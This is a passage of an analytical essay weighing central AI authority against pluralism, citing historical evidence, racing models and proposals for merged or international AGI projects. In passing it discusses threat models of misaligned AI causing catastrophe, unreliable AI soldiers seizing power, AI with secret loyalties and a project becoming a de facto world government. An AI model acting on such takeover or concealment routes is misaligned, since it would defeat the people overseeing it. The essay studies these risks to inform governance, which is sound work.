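He also claims that, under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts. Caplan's figures don't support this. The Great Leap Forward accounts for fewer than half of the 65 million deaths he attributes to Maoist China, and better farming advice would have saved few of the 25 million civilians killed by the Nazis. Caplan adds that these regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to change how people lived, and a ruler with no rivals could still want to do that.

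In the debate *How Risky Would It Be to Make Powerful AI Obey…* (2026), cousin_it answered Herd by pointing out that King Leopold treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, which suggests that the size of the power gap matters more than the ruler's character. Herd can reply that the Congo's rubber would be worthless to a ruler with unlimited wealth, though Leopold was not satisfied even with the comfort he already had as king.

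One commenter on Herd's essay made the related point that most bad people hurt others for small gains, so it is not much comfort that few of them are sadists. Herd answered that there would be no profit left to gain. That deals with money, but it is less convincing about status, sex or admiration, which a ruler can still want however rich he is.

### Selection, the contest and honest error

Herd considers what power does to an ordinary person, but the person who gains it may not be ordinary. In the debate, he guesses that under 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, and accepts that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. If 1 per cent of contenders for power are sadistic in this way, and each is ten times as likely to win as a contender who isn't, one of them will win about 9 per cent of the time, which is near the top of Herd's range. If each is thirty times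 as likely to win, the figure is about 23 per cent.

Herd agrees that competing for power also makes people worse, so his ruler would start at a low point and need a long time to recover. Forethought expects the tools for lock-in to arrive within years or decades of human-level AI, perhaps before the ruler has recovered. Herd thinks few rulers would bind themselves permanently, because that means giving up freedom. But Forethought suggests that a political extremist might do it to prove his loyalty to the cause, and a ruler who has just won power with the help of fanatics would have a strong reason to do the same.

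In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, while stable regimes later attract more cautious opportunists. Dictatorships therefore tend to become milder once the founders die and the opportunists take over. That change would not happen if the founder never died.

A well-meaning ruler can also be wrong. A kind ruler who gained permanent power in 1700 might have improved the treatment of slaves without thinking of freeing them. Herd lists a possible modern equivalent, a ruler who fails to see that some AI systems can suffer. He expects such errors to fade because nobody would gain from them, and because the ruler would hear critics and ask his AI whether they were right. To avoid the truth, the ruler would have to tell the AI to flatter him, and he would remember doing so.

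Several people who replied to the debate doubted that an all-powerful ruler would ask his AI for advice. One argued that moral progress often begins with discomfort, which such a ruler could always avoid, and imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he wants from an AI and never has to grow up. The ruler would also influence the AI's training before they first spoke. Cousin_it noted that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and that the American government has demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government.

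Herd shows that an absolute ruler would have fewer reasons for some kinds of cruelty, which people who quote "power corrupts" seldom consider. But a lower limit of 90 per cent on the chance of a good outcome seems too high. A strong selection effect alone could raise the risk of a very bad ruler above 10 per cent, even without counting well-meaning rulers who are mistaken.

### The break-even comparison

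To take invented figures, suppose a central authority prevents every other catastrophe but has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny. The chance of tyranny within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If there are instead ten independent actors, each with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, also about 39 per cent. On these figures, someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

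If the outcomes are not equally bad, the break-even point changes a lot. The table shows the highest risk of tyranny at which the authority is still the better choice, for the same ten actors.

| How bad permanent tyranny is, compared with the catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk over fifty years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 79% | 3.1% |
| Equally bad | 39% | 1.0% |
| Five times as bad | 7.9% | 0.16% |
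| Ten times as bad | 3.9% | 0.08% |

Which row applies depends mostly on whether people could recover from the catastrophe. If it killed 15 per cent of humanity, just enough to meet Bostrom's threshold, billions of survivors could rebuild, so a tyranny without end might well be many times worse. Extinction favours the authority because nobody would be left to recover, although Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

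The tyranny might also end. If it has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a decent authority with the same 1 per cent risk then takes over, the chance of living under tyranny in year fifty falls from 39 to 16 per cent. That chance never rises above 17 per cent, however long the arrangement lasts, whereas with no way out it passes 63 per cent after a century and keeps climbing. A country that could remove a bad authority within twenty years or so can therefore accept more risk in creating a central authority.

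The risk from the authority may arise when a ruler takes power rather than every year. In Herd's picture, most of the danger lies in who wins. If the authority carries a single 10 per cent risk at the start and none afterwards, the total risk from the ten actors exceeds it after about eleven years. But if a new ruler takes over every ten years, and each has a 10 per cent chance of making himself a permanent tyrant, the risk over fifty years is 41 per cent. A ruler who never dies would avoid the risk of later successions, but everything would then depend on that first ruler.

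Caplan's guesses favour the authority. If his 25 per cent applied to a thousand years under one government, the risk would be about 0.03 per cent a year, far below the break-even point of 1 per cent. Caplan still opposed world government, partly because he thought most of the dangers it would prevent were overblown. Anyone who agrees with him must think the ten actors are much safer than this example assumes.

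Each arrangement probably faces more than one kind of danger. If the central authority stops only nine in ten of the catastrophes that other actors would cause, its total risk over fifty years rises from 39 to 42 per cent. Rivalry can also end with one actor ruling the rest. If the ten actors face a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of that, on top of their risk of catastrophe, their total risk over the same period reaches 53 per cent.

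## What the history of states and institutions shows

The break-even comparison uses invented figures because there are no measured ones. No society has yet lived under an authority with powerful AI. But researchers have compared past states that concentrated power with states that divided it, to see which had more civil wars, grew faster and recovered better from disaster. These comparisons are rough because the states also differ in wealth, geography and neighbours.

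### Civil war and the regimes in between

Hobbes would have expected strong central rule to prevent civil war. In 2001 the political scientists Hegre, Ellingsen, Gates and Gleditsch tested a similar idea with data on civil wars from 1816 to 1992. They placed each country on the Polity index, which runs from full autocracy to full democracy, and found that the risk of civil war was low at both ends and highest in the middle. Intermediate regimes were more prone to civil war even long enough after a regime change for them to have settled, so the turmoil of transition did not fully explain the pattern.

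Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, found a flaw in the measure behind the finding that civil war is most likely in countries between autocracy and democracy. That finding appears to partly support both centralised power and pluralism, because it suggests that the danger lies in half-shared power. But parts of the Polity index include a category for factional politics that is often violent, so a country could land in the middle of the scale because it was already close to civil war. Vreeland concluded that the finding was about political violence and had little to do with institutions. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* notes that scholars have since challenged most results of this kind.

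Brookings (2017), an American think tank, reports that the low risk of civil war in settled democracies appears in several different sets of conflict data, while the result for hybrid regimes is less certain. Autocracies can look more peaceful than they are, because a count of civil wars leaves out killing by a government that faces no organised rebels, as in the Soviet Union in 1937, at the height of Stalin's terror.

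### When the ruler dies

If one person holds most of the power, a country's fortunes should depend heavily on who that person is. Comparing growth under different leaders can't show this, because slumps help to drive leaders out. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000, compared growth in the five years before and after each one, and tested whether the change was larger than that country's usual variation in growth.

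Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office, and found that individual leaders affected growth in autocracies. They estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. After ten years, that autocrat's country would be about 50 per cent richer than an otherwise identical one whose autocrat was one standard deviation worse than average. China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. The effect was strongest in autocracies where the ruler had no political parties or legislature to deal with. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference to growth.

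Across all 57 deaths of leaders, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero. Unchecked rule therefore seems to make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. In a world with dozens of autocrats, these outcomes combine to something near the average, but under one central authority the result for the whole world depends on that authority alone.

Only 22 of the leaders who died in the study's sample led democracies, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect there. Their result is also about economic growth. They found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they might have missed a change.

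Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution to economic growth. Of 650 leaders who held office for at least three years, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. Leaders' quality varied more in autocracies, but so did growth in general, and autocrats were no more common in this group of 45 than one would expect. Average growth during a leader's tenure was such a poor guide to the leader's contribution that assuming all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors.

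This makes it hard to choose a wise central ruler by his record. It is also a problem for pluralism, because the power to replace leaders helps less if voters can't tell from economic results which ones to replace, although they may still recognise a catastrophe.

### Kings, sultans and their soldiers

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs stayed on the throne in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. In the eighth century their reigns were about equally long. After that, the reigns of European kings grew steadily longer relative to those of sultans.

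Blaydes and Chaney think the difference came from how rulers raised their armies. European kings relied on local lords to supply soldiers, so they had to bargain with the lords and accept limits on their power. Many sultans relied on mamluks, whom they bought abroad as slaves and trained as soldiers. A sultan with a mamluk army needed the local elite less, yet his rule was less secure. Sharing power seems to have kept kings in power in medieval Europe, contrary to Hobbes's view that dividing power destroys it.

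Another possible explanation is that European kings increasingly passed the crown to the eldest son, which left fewer rivals with a plausible claim. Historians also disagree about whether "feudalism" describes a real system, and Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept* discusses that dispute using this study as an example. Nor does a king's long reign necessarily benefit anyone else, and Europe's secure monarchs spent much of their time at war with one another.

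### One empire and many kingdoms

The closest historical test of stability against resilience, in Holling's sense, is the comparison between China and Europe. Between AD 0 and 1800, one authority ruled China for a total of 1,008 years, while Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that unity helped China in good times but hurt it in bad ones. The empire avoided wasteful competition between states, so it could tax people less and its population grew faster in peacetime. But when its defences failed, the whole empire was left unprotected.

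China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. It may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed. Wars between states were more common in Europe, but before 1750 only two European wars killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. The Black Death caused Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome, and it spread regardless of political borders.

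One objection is that China had worse enemies, because it lay beside the steppe, whose mounted nomads could strike quickly and retreat where no army could follow. Even Guangzhou, in the far south, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is. The nomads may have caused both the unity and the deaths. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance that China was unified.

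Before 400, empires ruled both China and Europe, and from 400 to 600 both regions were fragmented. In neither period did China's population vary visibly more than Europe's, although the steppe was just as close. The difference appeared only after China became lastingly unified and Europe lastingly divided, which suggests that the steppe alone does not explain it. However, population figures for these centuries are very poor. Official records show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million in the third century, while a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million, because the collapsing state had lost track of its subjects. With only two regions to compare, the study makes the pluralist argument more plausible but is far from proving it.

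### Hunger and bad news

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and politicians who face an election have a reason to respond. India suffered repeated famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed millions, but none on that scale after independence, despite severe droughts. During the famine in Mao's China, local officials exaggerated their harvests and nobody could publicly contradict them. According to Sen, the leadership believed at the height of the famine that it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

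Countries differ in many ways, so comparisons within one country are useful. Using data on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that when food production fell, governments handed out more food in states where more people read newspapers. That fits Sen's mechanism, although states with more readers may have had more capable governments for other reasons.

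Sen also supplied the best counter-evidence. India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's because communist China had provided basic health care and food more widely. He and Jean Drèze calculated that this difference killed more people every eight years than the whole Chinese famine. A free press is good at exposing sudden disasters but much worse at keeping attention on ordinary malnutrition. An AI authority could likewise have an excellent record on everyday harms and still make one enormous mistake that nobody dared to report.

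### Testing Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) offers evidence about smaller institutions. It draws eight design principles from communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. The principles include letting users help change the rules, having monitors answer to users, and starting with small penalties that rise for repeat offenders. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found good support for the principles.

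The 91 studies are not a random sample, because researchers chose which communities to visit. Reviewers often had to judge from one written account both whether a community followed a principle and whether it had succeeded. Fish stocks and canals also usually decline slowly enough for people to learn from their errors.

Two of Ostrom's eight principles involve higher levels of authority. Governments must let users make their own rules, and large systems need several nested layers of organisation. The successful communities she studied are therefore evidence for polycentric governance, but they offer little support for doing without higher authority.

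### Keeping the bomb to a few states

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case for central restriction. In a televised debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). By March 1963, he feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). There were six or seven in 1975, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device the year before, and there are nine today.

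The difference could matter a great deal. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that could stumble into war with each other, while 25 would make 300. (Most pairs have no quarrel, so the risk would not rise in proportion.)

Governments limited the number of nuclear-armed states through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspections, export controls and pressure on allies. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan into giving up their weapons programmes. The policy failed with Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had joined the treaty before it built its bombs. The treaty does not account for the whole gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome, because Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, a "capacity" is less than an arsenal, and many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one.

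The nuclear non-proliferation regime is an unusual example of centralised oversight, because no single authority was in charge. Inspectors could report a violation but could not stop it, and two hostile superpowers did much of the enforcement because each had its own reasons to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Their task was made easier by a physical bottleneck, since plutonium and highly enriched uranium cannot be sent over the internet.

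Restriction left the existing bombs under a few central commands, and those commands came close to disaster. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety expert later concluded that the other safety devices on one of them had failed, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented it from exploding. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

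There has been no nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state, but this record does not rule out a dangerous level of risk. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding war for these 77 years would have been about 46 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, it would have been about 4 per cent. A yearly risk of 4 per cent or more is therefore hard to believe, but 1 per cent is consistent with the record. If a 1 per cent yearly risk continued for another two centuries, it would probably lead to a war that killed a great many people.

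### Who copes better in an emergency?

Central direction has had some impressive successes. The American government took charge of war production in the Second World War, and the country's factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, twice as many as in 1942. By contrast, in the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another and the federal government for masks and ventilators, which raised prices without increasing supply in the short run. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) concede in *Slaying the Dragon* that quick decisions from the top often work better than fragmented efforts in a crisis, although their paper is about a way to avoid hierarchy.

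Balietti and colleagues study organisations that run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and whose members vote with digital tokens. A few members tend to hold most of the tokens and many never vote, so an organisation with no formal leader can end up with an unofficial one. They see the same drift in the early internet, where small independent communities gave way to a few giant companies, so plural arrangements may need maintenance to stay plural.

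China's response to Covid-19 showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of central control. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease. The government then used lockdowns and mass testing to keep deaths very low for almost three years. When it abruptly ended this policy in December 2022, too few old people had received a full course of vaccine, and probably more than a million people died within about two months.

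The eradication of smallpox combined central coordination with local invention. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran the intensified campaign from 1967, and the last naturally occurring case came ten years later. But a team in eastern Nigeria had developed one of the campaign's main methods in late 1966. The team was short of vaccine, so it tried vaccinating only the people around each case, and this stopped the outbreak. The WHO could then spread the method to other countries much faster than those countries would have discovered it separately.

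### When institutions stop needing people

All this evidence comes from societies whose rulers needed large numbers of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is the main reason institutions have served people even moderately well. People influence institutions visibly through voting and consumer choice. They also have a less visible influence because states have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have had to educate people and give them some reason to cooperate.

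AI could remove this dependence without a sudden takeover. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and then much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. Citizens could try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies would have more and more money to influence politics and public opinion. People might stay rich for a time while losing their say in how society runs. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy.

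Kulveit and colleagues offer "rentier states", whose governments live off oil or similar income, as a partial precedent. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and because they collect little tax, their citizens have less influence over them.

The argument raises problems for both pluralism and centralised oversight. Competition pushes companies and countries to replace human workers and officials with AI, since those that don't may fall behind. A central authority could in principle slow this down for everyone at once. But it would also gain from AI officials that never refuse an order or build up a following, and its subjects would have no rival institution to turn to.

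History does not fit the argument perfectly. Plantation owners needed slaves for their labour, and the slaves got almost nothing in return, so being needed helps only people who can refuse to work. Conversely, retired people in rich democracies do little paid work but benefit greatly from the state because they vote. Botswana has relied largely on diamond income and has held regular elections since independence. Its first president, Seretse Khama, made the largest positive contribution to growth that Easterly and Pennings could detect anywhere. Good institutions can evidently survive resource wealth if they are in place before it arrives. However, Botswana still needed human soldiers and civil servants, and pensioners vote alongside workers whom the state needs.

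*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. But people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and protest for some time, and they might force a halt to AI development before they lose that ability. Much of the disagreement is about whether they would notice their loss of power soon enough, because Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth and better public services to hide it.

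### What would still hold

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the findings that depend on a ruler's need for people are the least safe guide to the future. The clearest example is the long reigns of European kings, who needed the support of their lords. The mamluk armies were the closest medieval equivalent to an AI security force, because they freed the sultan from bargaining with his own society. But mamluks had ambitions, and in 1250 they took over Egypt. A ruler whose AI soldiers reliably obeyed him would not need the lords' support or have to fear such a coup. If the soldiers were not reliable, they could take power from him and from everyone else.

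Sen's argument would survive in part. Well-run AI could tell a government about a failed harvest without newspapers, which would solve the problem of false reports if the ruler wanted the truth. But it would not give him a reason to feed people whose votes and labour he no longer needed. Ostrom's principles have a similar weakness, since they work among people who depend on the resource for their livelihood and can punish one another for abusing it.

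Unchecked rulers should still vary widely under powerful AI, and the differences between them could well grow. Jones and Olken found that individual leaders had large effects where no party or legislature constrained the autocrat, and AI could remove the remaining limits, such as officials who delay carrying out orders. Their method depended on rulers dying, and under an AI-backed regime even a ruler's death might not create a chance for change.

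If there are several separate states and one fails, the others can carry on, as long as the shock does not reach them all. This advantage does not depend on anyone's labour. Shocks were easier to contain when the threat was a mounted army. An engineered pandemic, or a flaw in an AI model that every government used, would be more like the Black Death, which struck many states.

The lessons of nuclear restriction apply to AI to the extent that AI has a bottleneck like enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the best candidate because few companies make them, but a trained model can be copied in minutes, whereas each new bomb needs its own fissile material. The lessons of nuclear near-accidents apply more directly. In 1983 the Soviet warning system gave a false alarm, and the officer on duty doubted it and could say so. If AI takes over such posts because it is faster, its designers will have to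 deliberately build in a way to question alarms.

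## One AI project or several

Several plans for governing AI would merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated 2025) examines how a merger would affect racing between developers, the concentration of power and the theft of AI models.

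### Racing

A developer with close rivals has a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing in the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition can also make AI safer, because rivals scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence on whether these measures work in the long run.

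The effect on racing with China is harder to predict, but Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify it. A merged project would pool the West's computing power, which could lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project could also be bureaucratic. One reader of the essay pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, so one big project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

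### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why rival AI teams cut corners on safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Hostility between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

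Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en), so

risk = 1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. The table gives the risk of disaster under this formula and under the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

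| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5, five teams | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

In this model, hostility between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does. A high μ, which means that skill matters more in the race, lowers the risk because skimping on safety then gains a team little. Knowing about capabilities never makes the race safer. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of hostility, so a leader only 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival (e = 1) takes a fifth of full precautions.

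The usual pattern has two exceptions. When hostility and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, five teams can be safer than two, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

A merger of five Western developers would leave two teams if China had one of its own. When teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the number of teams (n) multiplied by their hostility (e), so going from six teams to two lowers the risk unless hostility more than triples. It could, since rival states may fear each other much more than rival companies do. The model also covers only accidents, so it leaves out the possibility that the winner builds a perfectly safe AI and uses it to rule everyone else.

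### Newer models of racing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger, because a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety to speed as more firms share it. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them even if they quit. But an additional project could encourage private companies to be more careful if it is cautious and publicly funded, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

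A merger may also be unnecessary if a rule can bind every developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same limit on the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the limit, the benefit is much smaller.

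These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, and set the strength of competition so that the model reproduced the racing speed. The qualitative result is more useful than the figures. In Gan's model, separate companies under a binding rule can go as slowly as they would if they planned together. They would also slow down just as much if each published every discovery immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

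Under some conditions, rivals can hold back without an authority making them do so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if getting too far ahead of safety research carries little risk, but when the shared risk is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader does better to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. This restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

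Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can use what it learns to check that the other is holding back. Real developers choose safety levels repeatedly, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see companies' unreleased models.

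*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, the winner and the loser suffer equally from a catastrophe, so the prospect of one, however large, gives neither a reason to let the other go first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponents had just done. A game differs greatly from a company with a safety team, but the result suggests that the laggard in a race may be more dangerous than the leader.

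### Power concentration

A single project would have more resources than any one of its predecessors and fewer people able to challenge it. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, including AI with secret loyalties. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply, whereas a monopolist could keep its best AI for itself, leaving everyone else weaker by comparison. A single project would probably also be closer to the government, since the president can work more closely with one developer than with five.

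A careful design could offset some of this. For instance, the project might do only the expensive initial training and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the merged project would share its AI only because of a policy, which someone could reverse, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive. Power might also become concentrated with several projects if one of them pulled far ahead, so it is uncertain how much the merger itself would add to the concentration. Hadshar and Davidson think the effect could be anything from slight to massive.

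### Information security

AI models are files, and a thief who copies one gets most of what its developer spent years building. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and could probably draw on the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke foreign spies to attack earlier and more intensely. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would. The government could also keep several companies separate and help them secure themselves, or require them to.

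Hadshar and Davidson don't reach a firm conclusion on whether merging AI projects would make model theft less likely. They think a merger is more likely to keep models from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

A reader replied with invented figures. Suppose a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project, but a 33 per cent chance against each of three companies because he has to divide his efforts. His chance of getting at least one model from the three companies is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. Each company would have to cut his chance to about 21 per cent to bring the overall risk down to the single project's 50 per cent. Both figures hold only if the three break-ins are independent. If all three companies used the same defences and these always failed together, his chance would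 be 33 per cent, but he would get all three models.

### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson call the effect of merging AI projects very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on how likely misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept the rest of their analysis and still want a merger, if it allowed more time for safety work.

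They say they could also be wrong if the government can't secure several companies or regulate the race between them, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if somebody designs a single project with safeguards that work. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems right, and it makes the choice harder, because a good version of either needs a competent American government.

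Some people favour an early, well-designed merger of AI projects because they think one is coming anyway. Hadshar and Davidson don't think a merger is inevitable. Although rising costs will tend to reduce the number of developers, they say there is room for two as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. An intelligence explosion could put one developer far ahead, but the government could limit the gap by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the models it had trained with a tenth as much computing power.

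### More draws, or more chances to get it right

One reader objected that the essay had left out much of the argument from Bostrom's urn of inventions. Each AGI project draws a ball that may be a misaligned AI, so more projects mean more risk even if nobody races. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of drawing one, the chance that at least one of three projects does so is 14 per cent. The reader thought destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so a well-behaved AI built three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

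One of the essay's authors replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could find a way to align AI and share the method, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would alarm every other developer into taking more care. The objector doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

Suppose each project has an independent 40 per cent chance of building aligned AI. If one success is enough, five projects give a 92 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 40 per cent for one. If a single failure is fatal, five projects give only a 1 per cent chance. Developers who share methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring both five-project figures closer to 40 per cent. The author expected having at least one good project to matter more than avoiding a bad one for the next few years, but thought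 this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

The same reader argued that regulation strict enough to stop racing would be centralisation, since one body would decide who could train which models and how. The author answered that the essay uses "centralised" only for a single project doing the basic training. Both have a point. Oversight would be centralised if the regulator had the final say, but the regulator would not own the AI, and the companies would still employ experts who could contradict it. A later government could repeal the regulator's rules in a day, while rebuilding companies lost in a merger would take years.

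### One project with many governments

Several governments could share a single project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases its plan on Intelsat, a consortium of states that built a global satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban very large training runs outside the project unless it approved them, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

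The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would only just reach two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any major decision but not force one through, which would limit its power without putting anyone else in charge.

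Under the plan, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model. Forethought admits that the Americans might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead control its own share of the chips. The plan's author has become more hesitant about it, because an intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be muted and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

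A second note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why the membership could matter so much. If the first developer can align its AI, it has to decide whom the AI will obey, and the obvious choice is its own board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project could soon surpass every army and economy. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. A company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its home government is much stronger at the start and can take it over, whereas a national project has no higher authority above it.

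In this scenario, Forethought would prefer a group of democracies to any single government, since other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, because otherwise a country that could create millions of digital citizens might outvote the rest. The arrangement would be temporary, so that people could design a better one with the help of AGI.

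Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger because they fear concentrated power, the same concern that leads this note to favour a joint project. The two positions are compatible. Several projects are safer if regulators can stop the leader from pulling far ahead, but if one project is going to win regardless, it is better for many governments to share control of it.

### Shares for everyone

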